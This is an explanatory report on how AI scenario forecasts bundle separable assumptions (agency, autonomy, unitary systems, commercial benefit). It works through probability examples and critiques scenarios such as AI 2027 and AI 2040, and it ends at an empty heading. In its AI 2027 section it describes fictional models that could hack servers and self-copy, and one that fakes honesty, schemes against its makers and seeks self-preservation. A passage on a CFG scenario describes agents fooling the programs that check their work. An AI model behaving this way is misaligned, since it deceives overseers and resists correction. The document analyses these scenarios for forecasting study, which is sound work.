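# Bundled assumptions in AI scenario forecasting and how to separate them

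## What bundled assumptions are and how they change a probability

Governments, research groups and AI companies often think about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) through scenarios. A scenario describes one way the future could go and combines several features or events. For example, a company might build a system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, the system might pursue goals over months and act as a single entity, and the company might earn a fortune from it. These are at least four separate features, but a reader who finds the first one likely can easily accept the other three too. A bundled assumption is two or more separable features that a scenario treats as one, without arguing that they go together. Unbundling means stating the features separately and giving a probability to each combination.

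A definition can also contain bundled assumptions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for the broadly capable system at the centre of these scenarios, but Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that few people agree on what it means. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines independence from human control with skill at paid work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, lists the charter's definition among those based on task performance and omits the words "highly autonomous". A forecast using the shorter definition doesn't give the probability of AGI under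 the full one, which can be no higher because it adds a condition.

### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a probability, or a range of dates or values, for a stated event. For example, Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Such a forecast can turn out to be well or badly calibrated.

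A scenario, by contrast, rests on "a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions" about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and is neither a prediction nor a forecast, according to the IPCC's *Glossary S*, a page of definitions from the UN's climate science panel. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) likewise describes five futures, from a slowdown in AI progress to a rapid take-off, and puts their likelihoods outside its scope. The report expects the real future to mix elements from all five, so it does not expect the features of any one scenario to all occur together.

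Bundled assumptions do little harm when a planner wants to know how a policy would hold up if everything in a scenario happened at once. They cause problems when someone estimates a probability from the scenario. The two uses are hard to separate in practice, and Sarma and colleagues even advise decision-makers to use forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios, as prompts for preparation.

The British scenarios also include a small example of unbundling. The 2023 edition treated job losses to AI as part of a broader uncertainty about adoption. After comments from peer reviewers, the Government Office for Science separated the two, to avoid conflating how widely people use AI with how it affects employment. Two of the new scenarios assume the same level of AI capability and substantial adoption, but in one, labour markets adapt and many new roles appear, while in the other, AI displaces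 people from most tasks.

### Five features that scenarios tend to join

*General capability* is the ability to do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. A chess computer lacks it, however well it plays, because it does only one task. A chatbot that can translate a letter, explain a tax form and fix a spreadsheet formula has the necessary breadth, though it may or may not do those tasks at human level.

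*Agency* is making and carrying out multi-step plans in pursuit of a goal. Suppose a user wants to be in Leeds by noon on Friday for under £60. An assistant that compares the trains, buys the ticket and rebooks after a cancellation has agency, while a program that only lists the trains does not. Lassiter and Bent surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and found no standard definition of "agent". Researchers apply the word variously to systems that call on software tools, independently pursue a long objective, or adapt their behaviour over time.

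*Autonomy* is acting without a human directing or approving each step, as a driverless taxi does. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, points out that such a taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action, and that it must avoid accidents in split seconds, with no time to consult anyone.

Agency and autonomy are different properties, though many writers treat them as one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes them with two examples. A program that runs all day in the background, doing sums that nobody checks with a calculator as its only tool, has low agency because it can do so little, but its autonomy is high. A program with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback before going on has more agency and less autonomy. The essay defines agency as a capacity to form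 an intention and carry it out, which is looser than the plan-based definition above, but the examples work for both. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can choose how often a program must consult somebody without changing its capability or operating environment.

A *unitary system* is one AI with one set of goals, rather than many separate models or agents. An accountant who prepares a company's annual report alone is unitary in this sense, unlike an accounts department. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a software version of the department. One agent searches for market news and company filings, a second extracts the revenue figures, a third runs the trend analysis, and a coordinating agent hands out the work and writes the summary. Together they produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.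 Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think general capability might first appear in this form, as a "patchwork" of lesser agents, and they object that most AI safety research assumes a single "monolithic" AGI. The boundary can blur, since a thousand agents may all be copies of one model, and a group can behave as a coherent entity, as a corporation does. A system is unitary if it has one set of goals, however many programs are running. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, treats the unitary agent as one important special case in a large space of possible designs.

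*Commercial benefit* is the revenue or profit that a developer gains from a capability, as distinct from the value its users gain. A free navigation app may save its drivers an hour a week and earn its maker nothing. Users may also gain nothing from a capability, because legal, ethical or social barriers can keep a system from doing economically important work that it is technically able to do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise this as an objection to defining AGI by economic value. They conclude that a system's potential should be enough for it to count as AGI, whether or not anyone deploys it.

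### Frameworks that already score some features separately

Morris and colleagues replace the economic definition with a framework that has two main axes, performance (depth) and generality (breadth). Performance runs from "emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Generality is either narrow or general. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, counts as superhuman and narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, counted as general but only emerging, because a general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level.

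Autonomy has its own scale, with six levels that describe how a person and a system share the work: no AI, then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an agent that works alone. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels, as Morris and colleagues put it, but doesn't determine which level people use. A developer could build an AGI and not let it act autonomously, or allow autonomy only for some purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, gives the framework high marks for stating exactly what role autonomy plays, but only partial marks for how it translates human percentiles into levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) takes the separation further on the capability side, with a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that a general system should match.

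The framework by Morris and colleagues is meant to separate features of AI systems, but it still bundles some assumptions together. They expect capability and autonomy to rise together, and think full autonomy is likely only once a general system reaches the virtuoso level. They also assume that a system at the top level of autonomy behaves as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when it should. Yet they list misalignment, a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend, among the risks at that same level.

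Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters), goal complexity, and generality. Goal complexity comes closest to agency in the planning sense, since its middle and upper levels require a system to break a goal into subgoals and order them. They then profile four systems.

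| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The four features are distinct, since the columns don't all rank the systems in the same order. The Waymo car has the most autonomy of the four systems but less generality than either chatbot. AlphaGo has the same level of autonomy as Claude but is two levels lower on generality. Giving a chatbot a browser and other tools can change its efficacy without changing the underlying model.

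These scores are two researchers' judgments of four systems that are now old, and some are debatable. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for goal complexity, which requires breaking a complex goal into subgoals, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that it lacks the reasoning to do this once goals become complex enough. The levels on each scale only show order, so a 3 in one column doesn't represent the same amount as a 3 in another. The table is good evidence that a system can score high on one feature and low on another, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in much more capable systems. Neither framework scores the other two features, which are whether there is one system or many and who profits.

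### The arithmetic of joined features

Two rules of probability govern what happens when a forecaster joins features or separates them.

The chain rule gives a joint probability, the probability that several things are all true. Take the probability of the first thing, multiply it by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For agency (A), a single system (S) and commercial benefit (C), with the upright bar standing for "given":

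P(A and S and C) = P(A) × P(S | A) × P(C | A and S)

The terms after the first are conditional probabilities, so they account for any dependence between the features. If agency tends to produce a single system, P(S | A) is higher than P(S), and multiplying the unconditional probabilities gives the wrong answer.

The law of total probability says how likely an outcome is when it can come about in several ways. List combinations that cover every possibility without overlapping. For each one, multiply its probability by the probability of the outcome within it, and add up the results. With B for a bad outcome and "not" for the absence of a feature:

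P(B) = P(B | A and S) × P(A and S) + P(B | A, not S) × P(A, not S) + P(B | S, not A) × P(S, not A) + P(B | neither) × P(neither)

A bundled forecast uses the first of these four terms, or only the first half of it, and drops the rest.

A bundle is harmless when each feature makes the next nearly certain. For example, someone who forecasts a city full of driverless taxis may assume without argument that the taxis act autonomously, because a taxi that waited for approval at every junction would not be in service. If five features each have a probability of 0.99 given the ones before, all five hold with probability 0.95. At 0.9 each the figure is 0.59, and at 0.7 it is 0.17, although a story with five steps of that kind may still read as one natural sequence. Experiments have found that people judge joint probabilities poorly. But multiplying many stages can also make an estimate too low, if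 the forecaster gives the stages probabilities that are too low or includes stages that the outcome does not require. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The size of the error has an exact expression. Write K for the whole bundle. Splitting the world into K and not-K and applying the law of total probability gives:

P(B | K) − P(B) = P(not K) × [P(B | K) − P(B | not K)]

The left side is the amount by which someone who takes the bundle for granted overstates the risk. It is close to zero if the bundle is almost sure to hold, and zero if the outcome is equally likely with and without the bundle. Assuming the bundle is therefore also harmless when its features can occur separately but their separation doesn't change the probability of the outcome. If the bracket is negative, assuming the bundle understates the risk.

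### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that AI with general capability exists. The probability that it has agency is 0.8. The probability that it is a single system is 0.5 if it has agency and 0.2 if it does not. The risk of a bad outcome is 20% if the AI has agency and is a single system, 8% with agency only, 2% with a single system only, and 1% with neither.

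| Combination | Probability | Risk within it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, single system | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 20% | 8.00 points |
| Agency, many systems | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 8% | 3.20 points |
| No agency, single system | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 2% | 0.08 points |
| No agency, many systems | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 1% | 0.16 points |
| All four | 1.00 | | 11.44 points |

Three people with the same beliefs could now give three different answers. The first assumes that capable AI will be a single agent and reports a risk of 20%, which is the risk from such an AI if it came about, not the overall risk from capable AI. The second remembers that the full bundle has only a 0.40 chance of holding, multiplies 20% by 0.40, and reports 8% (the match with the 8% in the second row is a coincidence). This figure is the probability that the bundled story comes true and ends badly. Using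 it as the overall risk treats every other future as safe, so it can only be a lower bound, because the remaining combinations may add risk but can't subtract any. The third adds up all four rows and gets 11.4%.

The chain rule's conditional terms matter even in this small case. The probability of a single system over all futures is 0.40 + 0.04 = 0.44. Someone who assumed the two features were independent would multiply 0.8 by 0.44 and get 0.35 for the full bundle instead of 0.40.

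The 11.4% is still conditional on general capability. To get the overall risk, a forecaster would multiply it by the probability that such capability arrives, then add the risk from scenarios in which it does not.

Unbundling can raise an estimate as well as lower it, as it did here from 20% to 11.4%. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups of agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and that responsibility is hard to trace when many agents contribute to a result. Someone who takes these dangers seriously might put the risk from many agents at 30% instead of 8%. With the other numbers unchanged, the second row then contributes 12 percentage points and the total becomes 20.2%, slightly above the 20% estimated by the person who assumed the bundle. The bundle overstates the total risk if the risk from many agents is below 29.4% and understates it if that risk is higher.

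The number of judgments this method requires grows quickly with the number of features. Even this example needed seven, three for the probabilities of the combinations and four for the risks within them. Five yes-or-no features would need 63. Few people have considered views on that many questions about AI, and a forecaster who fills in the table by guesswork may do worse than one who thinks hard about a single story. This is a fair argument for leaving features joined when there is good reason to think they go together.

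A bundled assumption can also misstate where the risk comes from, even when the total is nearly right. With the original numbers, a single agentic system accounted for about 70% of the risk. With the changed number, it accounts for about 40% and many agents acting together account for nearly 60%, but the total is still within a quarter of a percentage point of the bundled answer. A developer who had assumed a single agent from the start would estimate the total risk almost exactly but guard mainly against the smaller part of it.

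## What published AI scenarios assume and which parts came true

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most widely read AI scenario of recent years, combines nearly all of these features. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of 2027. OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and by December 2027 it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In a July 2026 podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours summarizes the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and counts US Vice President JD Vance among the story's millions of readers. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His group, the AI Futures Project, also publishes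 probability forecasts, which makes it unusually easy to compare its scenarios with what its members believe.

### How AI 2027 gets from one step to the next

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue most fully for coding automation. In their scenario, OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. They estimate that date by extending a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of coding task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The forecast starts with a horizon of 30 minutes. The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before. A superhuman coder needs a horizon of slightly more than a year.

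Assuming that doublings get easier cuts the forecast time roughly in half. The horizon has to double about twelve times to reach a working year, or about 2,000 hours. At a steady four months each, that takes 48 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, it takes about 23 months, which is also the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and the arrival of its superhuman coder. The scenario gives three reasons to expect faster doublings: the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller for people than the step from one day to two, the trend since 2024 has been quicker than the longer trend, and AI will by then be doing part of AI research. But research automation is the scenario's next step after coding automation, so the argument for coding automation already assumes some research automation.

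In the story, five months separate the superhuman coder from a system that beats every human at all the cognitive work of AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that people working without AI help would need about 3.5 years to make that advance. They divide this by the speed-up from AI, which grows from 5 times to 25 times along the way, and get about four months. With a constant speed-up of 5 times it would take more than eight months, and with 2 times it would take 21 months. They do allow for bottlenecks, such as the scarce computing power needed for experiments. This is partly why OpenBrain's algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, even though it runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder. They also think the events of 2027 could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

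*AI 2027* assumes OpenBrain's initial lead without arguing for it. The scenario invents the company to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. It does argue that the same head start becomes worth more each month, because OpenBrain uses its best models on its own research. By August 2027, OpenBrain holds 20% of the world's AI computing power and the other American companies hold 50% between them, but they stay behind because OpenBrain automated its research first.

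The scenario also treats many copies of a model as a single agent. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, and the narrative starts to describe what the whole collective wants and does under the name "Agent-4". A footnote defends this on the grounds that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer factions. It adds that an individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as corporations do. The argument has substance but is selective, because it uses the comparison with corporations to explain why the collective would want to survive but ignores it where it would suggest internal conflict.

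Kokotajlo and colleagues are most openly unsure about what goals AI systems would have. They write that the literature has no consensus on this and that they chose one hypothesis for the sake of concreteness. Early in 2027 in their scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds that a model called Agent-2 could hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection. They point out that this doesn't mean Agent-2 wants to. A later model, Agent-4, becomes dangerous through training that teaches it to succeed at long, difficult tasks and rewards it for appearing honest wherever nobody can check whether it is. It ends up valuing AI progress and its own influence, and it schemes against its makers. The scenario also assumes that the models reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the models that automate research still reason in mostly faithful English,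 misalignment would be much easier to notice and the outlook would be "more optimistic".

Money gets the least attention in AI 2027. In a footnote, AI companies' revenues triple over 2025, annual spending on datacentres doubles to $400 billion, and OpenBrain's valuation reaches $1 trillion. OpenBrain later keeps Agent-2 for its own research and releases smaller, cheaper models to the public. Its best system therefore earns nothing directly, so the scenario depends on investors continuing to fund growth on the strength of lesser products and expectations. That assumption needs to be checked against economic evidence.

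| Feature | What AI 2027 depicts | How the authors support it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding automation | Superhuman coder in March 2027 | Extended trend in time horizons, checked with a second method |
| Research automation | Superhuman researcher in August, superintelligence in December | Human research time divided by an estimated AI speed-up |
| One leading company | Competitors 3–9 months behind | Head start assumed, its growing value argued |
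| One system | 300,000 copies act as a collective | Short argument in a footnote |
| Goals of its own | Agent-4 schemes against OpenBrain | Detailed hypothesis that the authors call uncertain |
| Revenue that funds growth | Revenues triple and datacentre spending doubles | Projected figures, with little about what would happen if they fell short |

AI 2027 dates the superhuman coder, its best-supported step, to March 2027. Its authors' median estimates for that step ranged from 2028 to 2030, so each of them thought it less likely than not by the date in the story. They set the story in 2027 because it was roughly the single most likely year, which can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Many readers took the title as a prediction, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct this.

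### Two scenarios that join different things

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The development that would have taken "just a single year" takes about a decade, as co-author Thomas Larsen put it in Axios' *First look* (2026).

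*Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the mechanism in a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios. The two governments track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them into datacentres that each side can inspect. Existing companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at the level of top human experts. Safety at that stage depends mainly on control. The AIs work inside guarded datacentres, and AIs from other companies and countries watch them for suspicious behaviour.

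*AI 2040* separates most of the features that appear together in *AI 2027*. Very high general capability exists for years without superintelligence. Several companies in several countries have it, so there is no single leader, and the AIs do an enormous amount of work with limited autonomy. The two scenarios come from largely the same forecasters and start from a similar view of the technology, but in *AI 2040* governments stop the race. The forecasters therefore treat the single leader and the sudden jump to superintelligence as consequences of racing, not of capability itself.

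The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also bundles assumptions. Alexander writes that the American government is wise "by narrative fiat", while every other country has to behave believably. A reader commenting on the project's announcement said the scenario assumes, without stating it, that American leaders will see AI policy and rivalry with China as one problem by 2028, and that the government will leave AI companies in private hands despite strong motives to take them over. On LessWrong, another reader attacked the assumption that dangerous AI needs huge computing power, arguing that someone might discover and publish an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, which inspecting large datacentres would not prevent. A third replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but agreed that the question was crucial.

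In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said readers should treat the main recommendations in *AI 2040* as choices and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them. This makes the scenario a conditional forecast. The group gives something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. Few scenarios include enough estimates to calculate the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe, but here multiplying 5–20% by 85% gives about 4–17%.

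In *AI 2040*, society changes quickly by ordinary standards, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. Kokotajlo nevertheless expects society to change much more slowly than the AIs' thinking speed would suggest, because people still think at their usual pace. Social effects are slow in "The Plateau", one of five scenarios in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. In that scenario, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, a shortage of data limits progress, and AI agents learn to fool the programs that check their work. Businesses take years to adopt the technology, and funding dries up.

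The Plateau, though less alarming, also bundles separate assumptions. It combines slow adoption with slow technical progress, but hospitals and courts could take a decade to change their procedures while AI systems improved every month. CFG also associates fast progress with fully autonomous, general-purpose agents and gradual progress with narrower, application-specific systems. Speed, autonomy and generality therefore vary together across the scenarios, and a future of slow progress towards general agents doesn't clearly fit any of them.

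### The case for concrete stories, and the case against

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, repeatedly asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

AI 2027 defends this method mainly on the grounds that vague claims about the future are hard to criticise. A prediction that China steals a model in February 2027 can be checked once that month has passed, unlike a claim that AI may become dangerous within a few years. Critics of a detailed story can say which step fails and what would happen instead, and everyone can check later who was right. The team offered prizes for rival scenarios. They also found that writing out the whole picture made them notice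 connections between events that they had overlooked, or change their minds about how likely something was. Military planners play through a war over Taiwan for similar reasons.

But a critic may find every step plausible and still reject the story. From mid-2025 to September 2027, the scenario covers 14 periods. If each has a 90% chance of going roughly as described, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all 14 do is only 23%, even though no single period is a good target for criticism. The request to name the failing step is unfair to this critic, who thinks at least one will probably fail but that nobody can tell which. Manuel, an Effective Altruism Forum user, reposted half the scenario there and asked for good critiques. One commenter offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, which is a way to disagree with the conclusion without picking a step.

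This calculation risks the multiple-stage fallacy because it treats every event in the story as necessary. OpenBrain could still lose control of Agent-4 if China failed to steal the model. AI 2027 presents itself as one of many possible futures and aims only to "rhyme with reality". On that reading, the probability of the exact story matters much less than which events the ending requires. Research automation and misaligned goals look necessary for the loss of control, but the theft, the precise dates and the public protests don't. A single leading company is harder to classify, because it matters a great deal for the concentration of power but less for whether an AI deceives the people who train it. AI 2027 could have made criticism easier by marking these differences.

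### Unstated assumptions in academic papers

*AI 2027* states many of its assumptions in footnotes. Academic writing about the same dangers often doesn't, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). They found 233 records in Scopus and Web of Science and removed 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after close reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers, using a shared list of questions about definitions, probabilities and background conditions.

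They found three main patterns. Many papers define AI by comparison with people and treat success on games and benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable proportion also bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, usually by assuming that these will appear as performance improves. These papers then tend to shift from discussing AI to discussing AGI without clearly defining either. In this report's terms, they bundle capability with inner states that may be quite separate from it.

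Calculations of dates and probabilities are also very common. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers make a speculative claim look objective. One paper in the sample puts the chance of AGI within a few years at 5% and assumes that human-level AI becomes an existential risk as soon as anyone creates it. This assumption sets the probability of existential risk, given human-level AI, at one, which excludes the possibility that a capable system is harmless or under control.

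Almost none of the papers discusses the chips, investment, institutions or politics that AI development depends on. Instead, AI appears as a "stand-alone" agent whose abilities simply grow. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits and diminishing returns from research. Bareis and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for readers. Two of its questions are especially useful for finding bundled assumptions: whether the subject changes from AI to AGI partway through, and whether the argument covers ownership, infrastructure or regulation.

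It is less clear how far these findings extend, because the search took place on 27 September 2024, six months before *AI 2027* came out, and excluded the blogs, books and reports where much of this debate happens. The criticisms apply only partly to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their story doesn't depend on whether AIs are sentient, and they give figures for chips, electricity and datacentre spending, but they also make the kind of numerical forecast that the reviewers distrust. The review also uses words such as "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether 30 or 60 of the 81 papers assume machine consciousness.

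The reviewers openly want to move attention from extreme future outcomes to present harms. They call some of the papers quasi-messianic and conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths. Other readers might have sorted the same papers differently. Bareis and colleagues have good evidence that authors often leave assumptions undefended, but undefended assumptions, alone or bundled, can still turn out to be right.

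### The record of an earlier scenario

Kokotajlo's earlier work was one reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the post's claims about 2022 to 2024.

| Year described | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect |
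|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three (sum of the rows) | 19 | 9 | 7 |

More than half the claims were fully correct, and a fifth were wrong. The share of fully correct claims fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. One would expect that decline from a story in which each year builds on the last, although distant events are also harder to predict. The grades are rough. According to *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, the reviewer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) contains a further evaluation by Kokotajlo himself.

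The technical claims seem to have done better than the social and political ones. Kokotajlo correctly expected language models to reason step by step in text, developers to get better answers by spending more computing power on each question, and training runs to cost $100 million. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that it didn't happen. He correctly predicted American limits on chip exports to China, but he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. His timing was also off on a technical prediction, as an AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years sooner than he expected. A few examples can't establish a general rule, but the propaganda case shows how a bundled prediction can fail. Language models did become able to write persuasive text in bulk, but the expected flood of propaganda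 also depended on other conditions, including people who wanted to produce it and audiences it would reach.

### How the 2025 predictions in AI 2027 turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events. They gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress", where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they added that a preliminary analysis of newer data pointed to about 75%.

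| Measure | Prediction in AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Coding time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuation of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
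| Speed-up of AI software research from using AI | Modest speed-up in 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

Individual predictions varied widely around the 65% average. The best score on the software test was 72% when the forecast began and had risen 2.5 points by mid-2025, compared with the 13 predicted. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the scenario. Most of the non-numerical predictions for 2025 held up. AI companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could place orders and make bookings, and few people used them. Programmers gave coding agents more independence, but seldom used them through workplace chat programs, as the scenario had predicted they would.

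Lifland and Kokotajlo's choices affect the result. They got the 65% figure by averaging within categories first. Averaging over the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they consider less informative. The time-horizon result also depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was on pace with a central path from their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 of the pace of the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The research speed-up fell behind mainly because they lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025.

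Authors who grade their own predictions can pick the measures on which they did well. Here they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and chose the less flattering average, which counts in their favour. A more serious limit is that only some claims can be graded. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that claims about benchmarks and revenue can be tested strictly, but claims about whether a model is aligned cannot, at least until something goes badly wrong. The 2025 part was also the easy part to predict, because Kokotajlo and colleagues had based it on extending existing trends, and they had warned that their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. Success there is evidence that they read trends well, but it is little evidence about whether Agent-4 would have goals of its own or whether its copies would act as one.

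At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff shifts that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. So for most of 2026, the scenario looked broadly right about direction but at least a year too early.

### The acceleration of late 2026

That assessment changed in November, after METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, putting the speedup five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

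The result surprised them because they had updated their forecasts less than three months earlier, and the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as a system that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

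Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent rate of improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, points to a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report points to mid-2028. When the group keeps only the runs of its main model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median is February 2027, although adding an estimate for May makes it later. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The METR report, which influenced the new forecasts most, concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

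Even the low end of METR's range is hard to reconcile with The Plateau, a CFG scenario in which a shortage of training data holds back models by 2026. The scenario's slow adoption could still happen, but it would have to come from regulation, habit or cost rather than a lack of capable AI.

### When the parts arrive at different speeds

If every part of a scenario ran at 75% of its predicted pace, the same events would happen, but later. Uneven delays disrupt a scenario more, because whether one event leads to another often depends on what else is happening at the time.

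The importance of OpenBrain's lead, for example, depends on how much AI speeds up research. In June 2027 of the story, AI makes overall progress about five times as fast as normal, so a six-month lead equals 30 months of ordinary progress. With the speed-up of 1.7 estimated for November 2026, the same lead equals about ten months, a gap that competitors could more easily close by hiring staff, buying chips or copying methods. A smaller speed-up therefore weakens the case for a single dominant company, even if the head start is as long as predicted.

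In the story, OpenBrain has the most money, the best models and the fastest research. No real company has had all three advantages at the same time. Lifland and Kokotajlo used OpenAI's revenue and valuation to grade the story's finances, but the best mid-2025 score on the software test came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the research acceleration reported in November was also Anthropic's. A forecaster who scores each measure against whichever company fits best could find that every individual prediction came true and miss that they didn't all come true for the same company.

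Revenue also shows why a link should not be treated as simply confirmed or refuted. It ran slightly ahead of *AI 2027* in 2025, but it was the clearest miss of "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted annualized AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026, and *How did Leopold do?*, an assessment done largely with Claude, puts the best figure at $60 billion. Both scenarios link greater capability to rapidly growing revenue. Revenue did grow rapidly, but whether that counts as a success depends on how much revenue each scenario required.

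Events may also happen in a different order than a scenario predicts. *AI 2027* has AI systems pass certain coding milestones first and then speed up research. By November 2026 the research speed-up was ahead of the scenario, while the latest overall grading, from July, put the measured quantities at about three-quarters of the predicted pace. Perhaps everything accelerated between July and November, in which case a new grading would show the other measures catching up. Or perhaps AI can speed up research a good deal before it reaches the milestones that the scenario puts first. In that case, anyone waiting for those milestones as a warning would get less notice than the scenario implied.

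## Arguments on whether capable AI must be an agent or a single system

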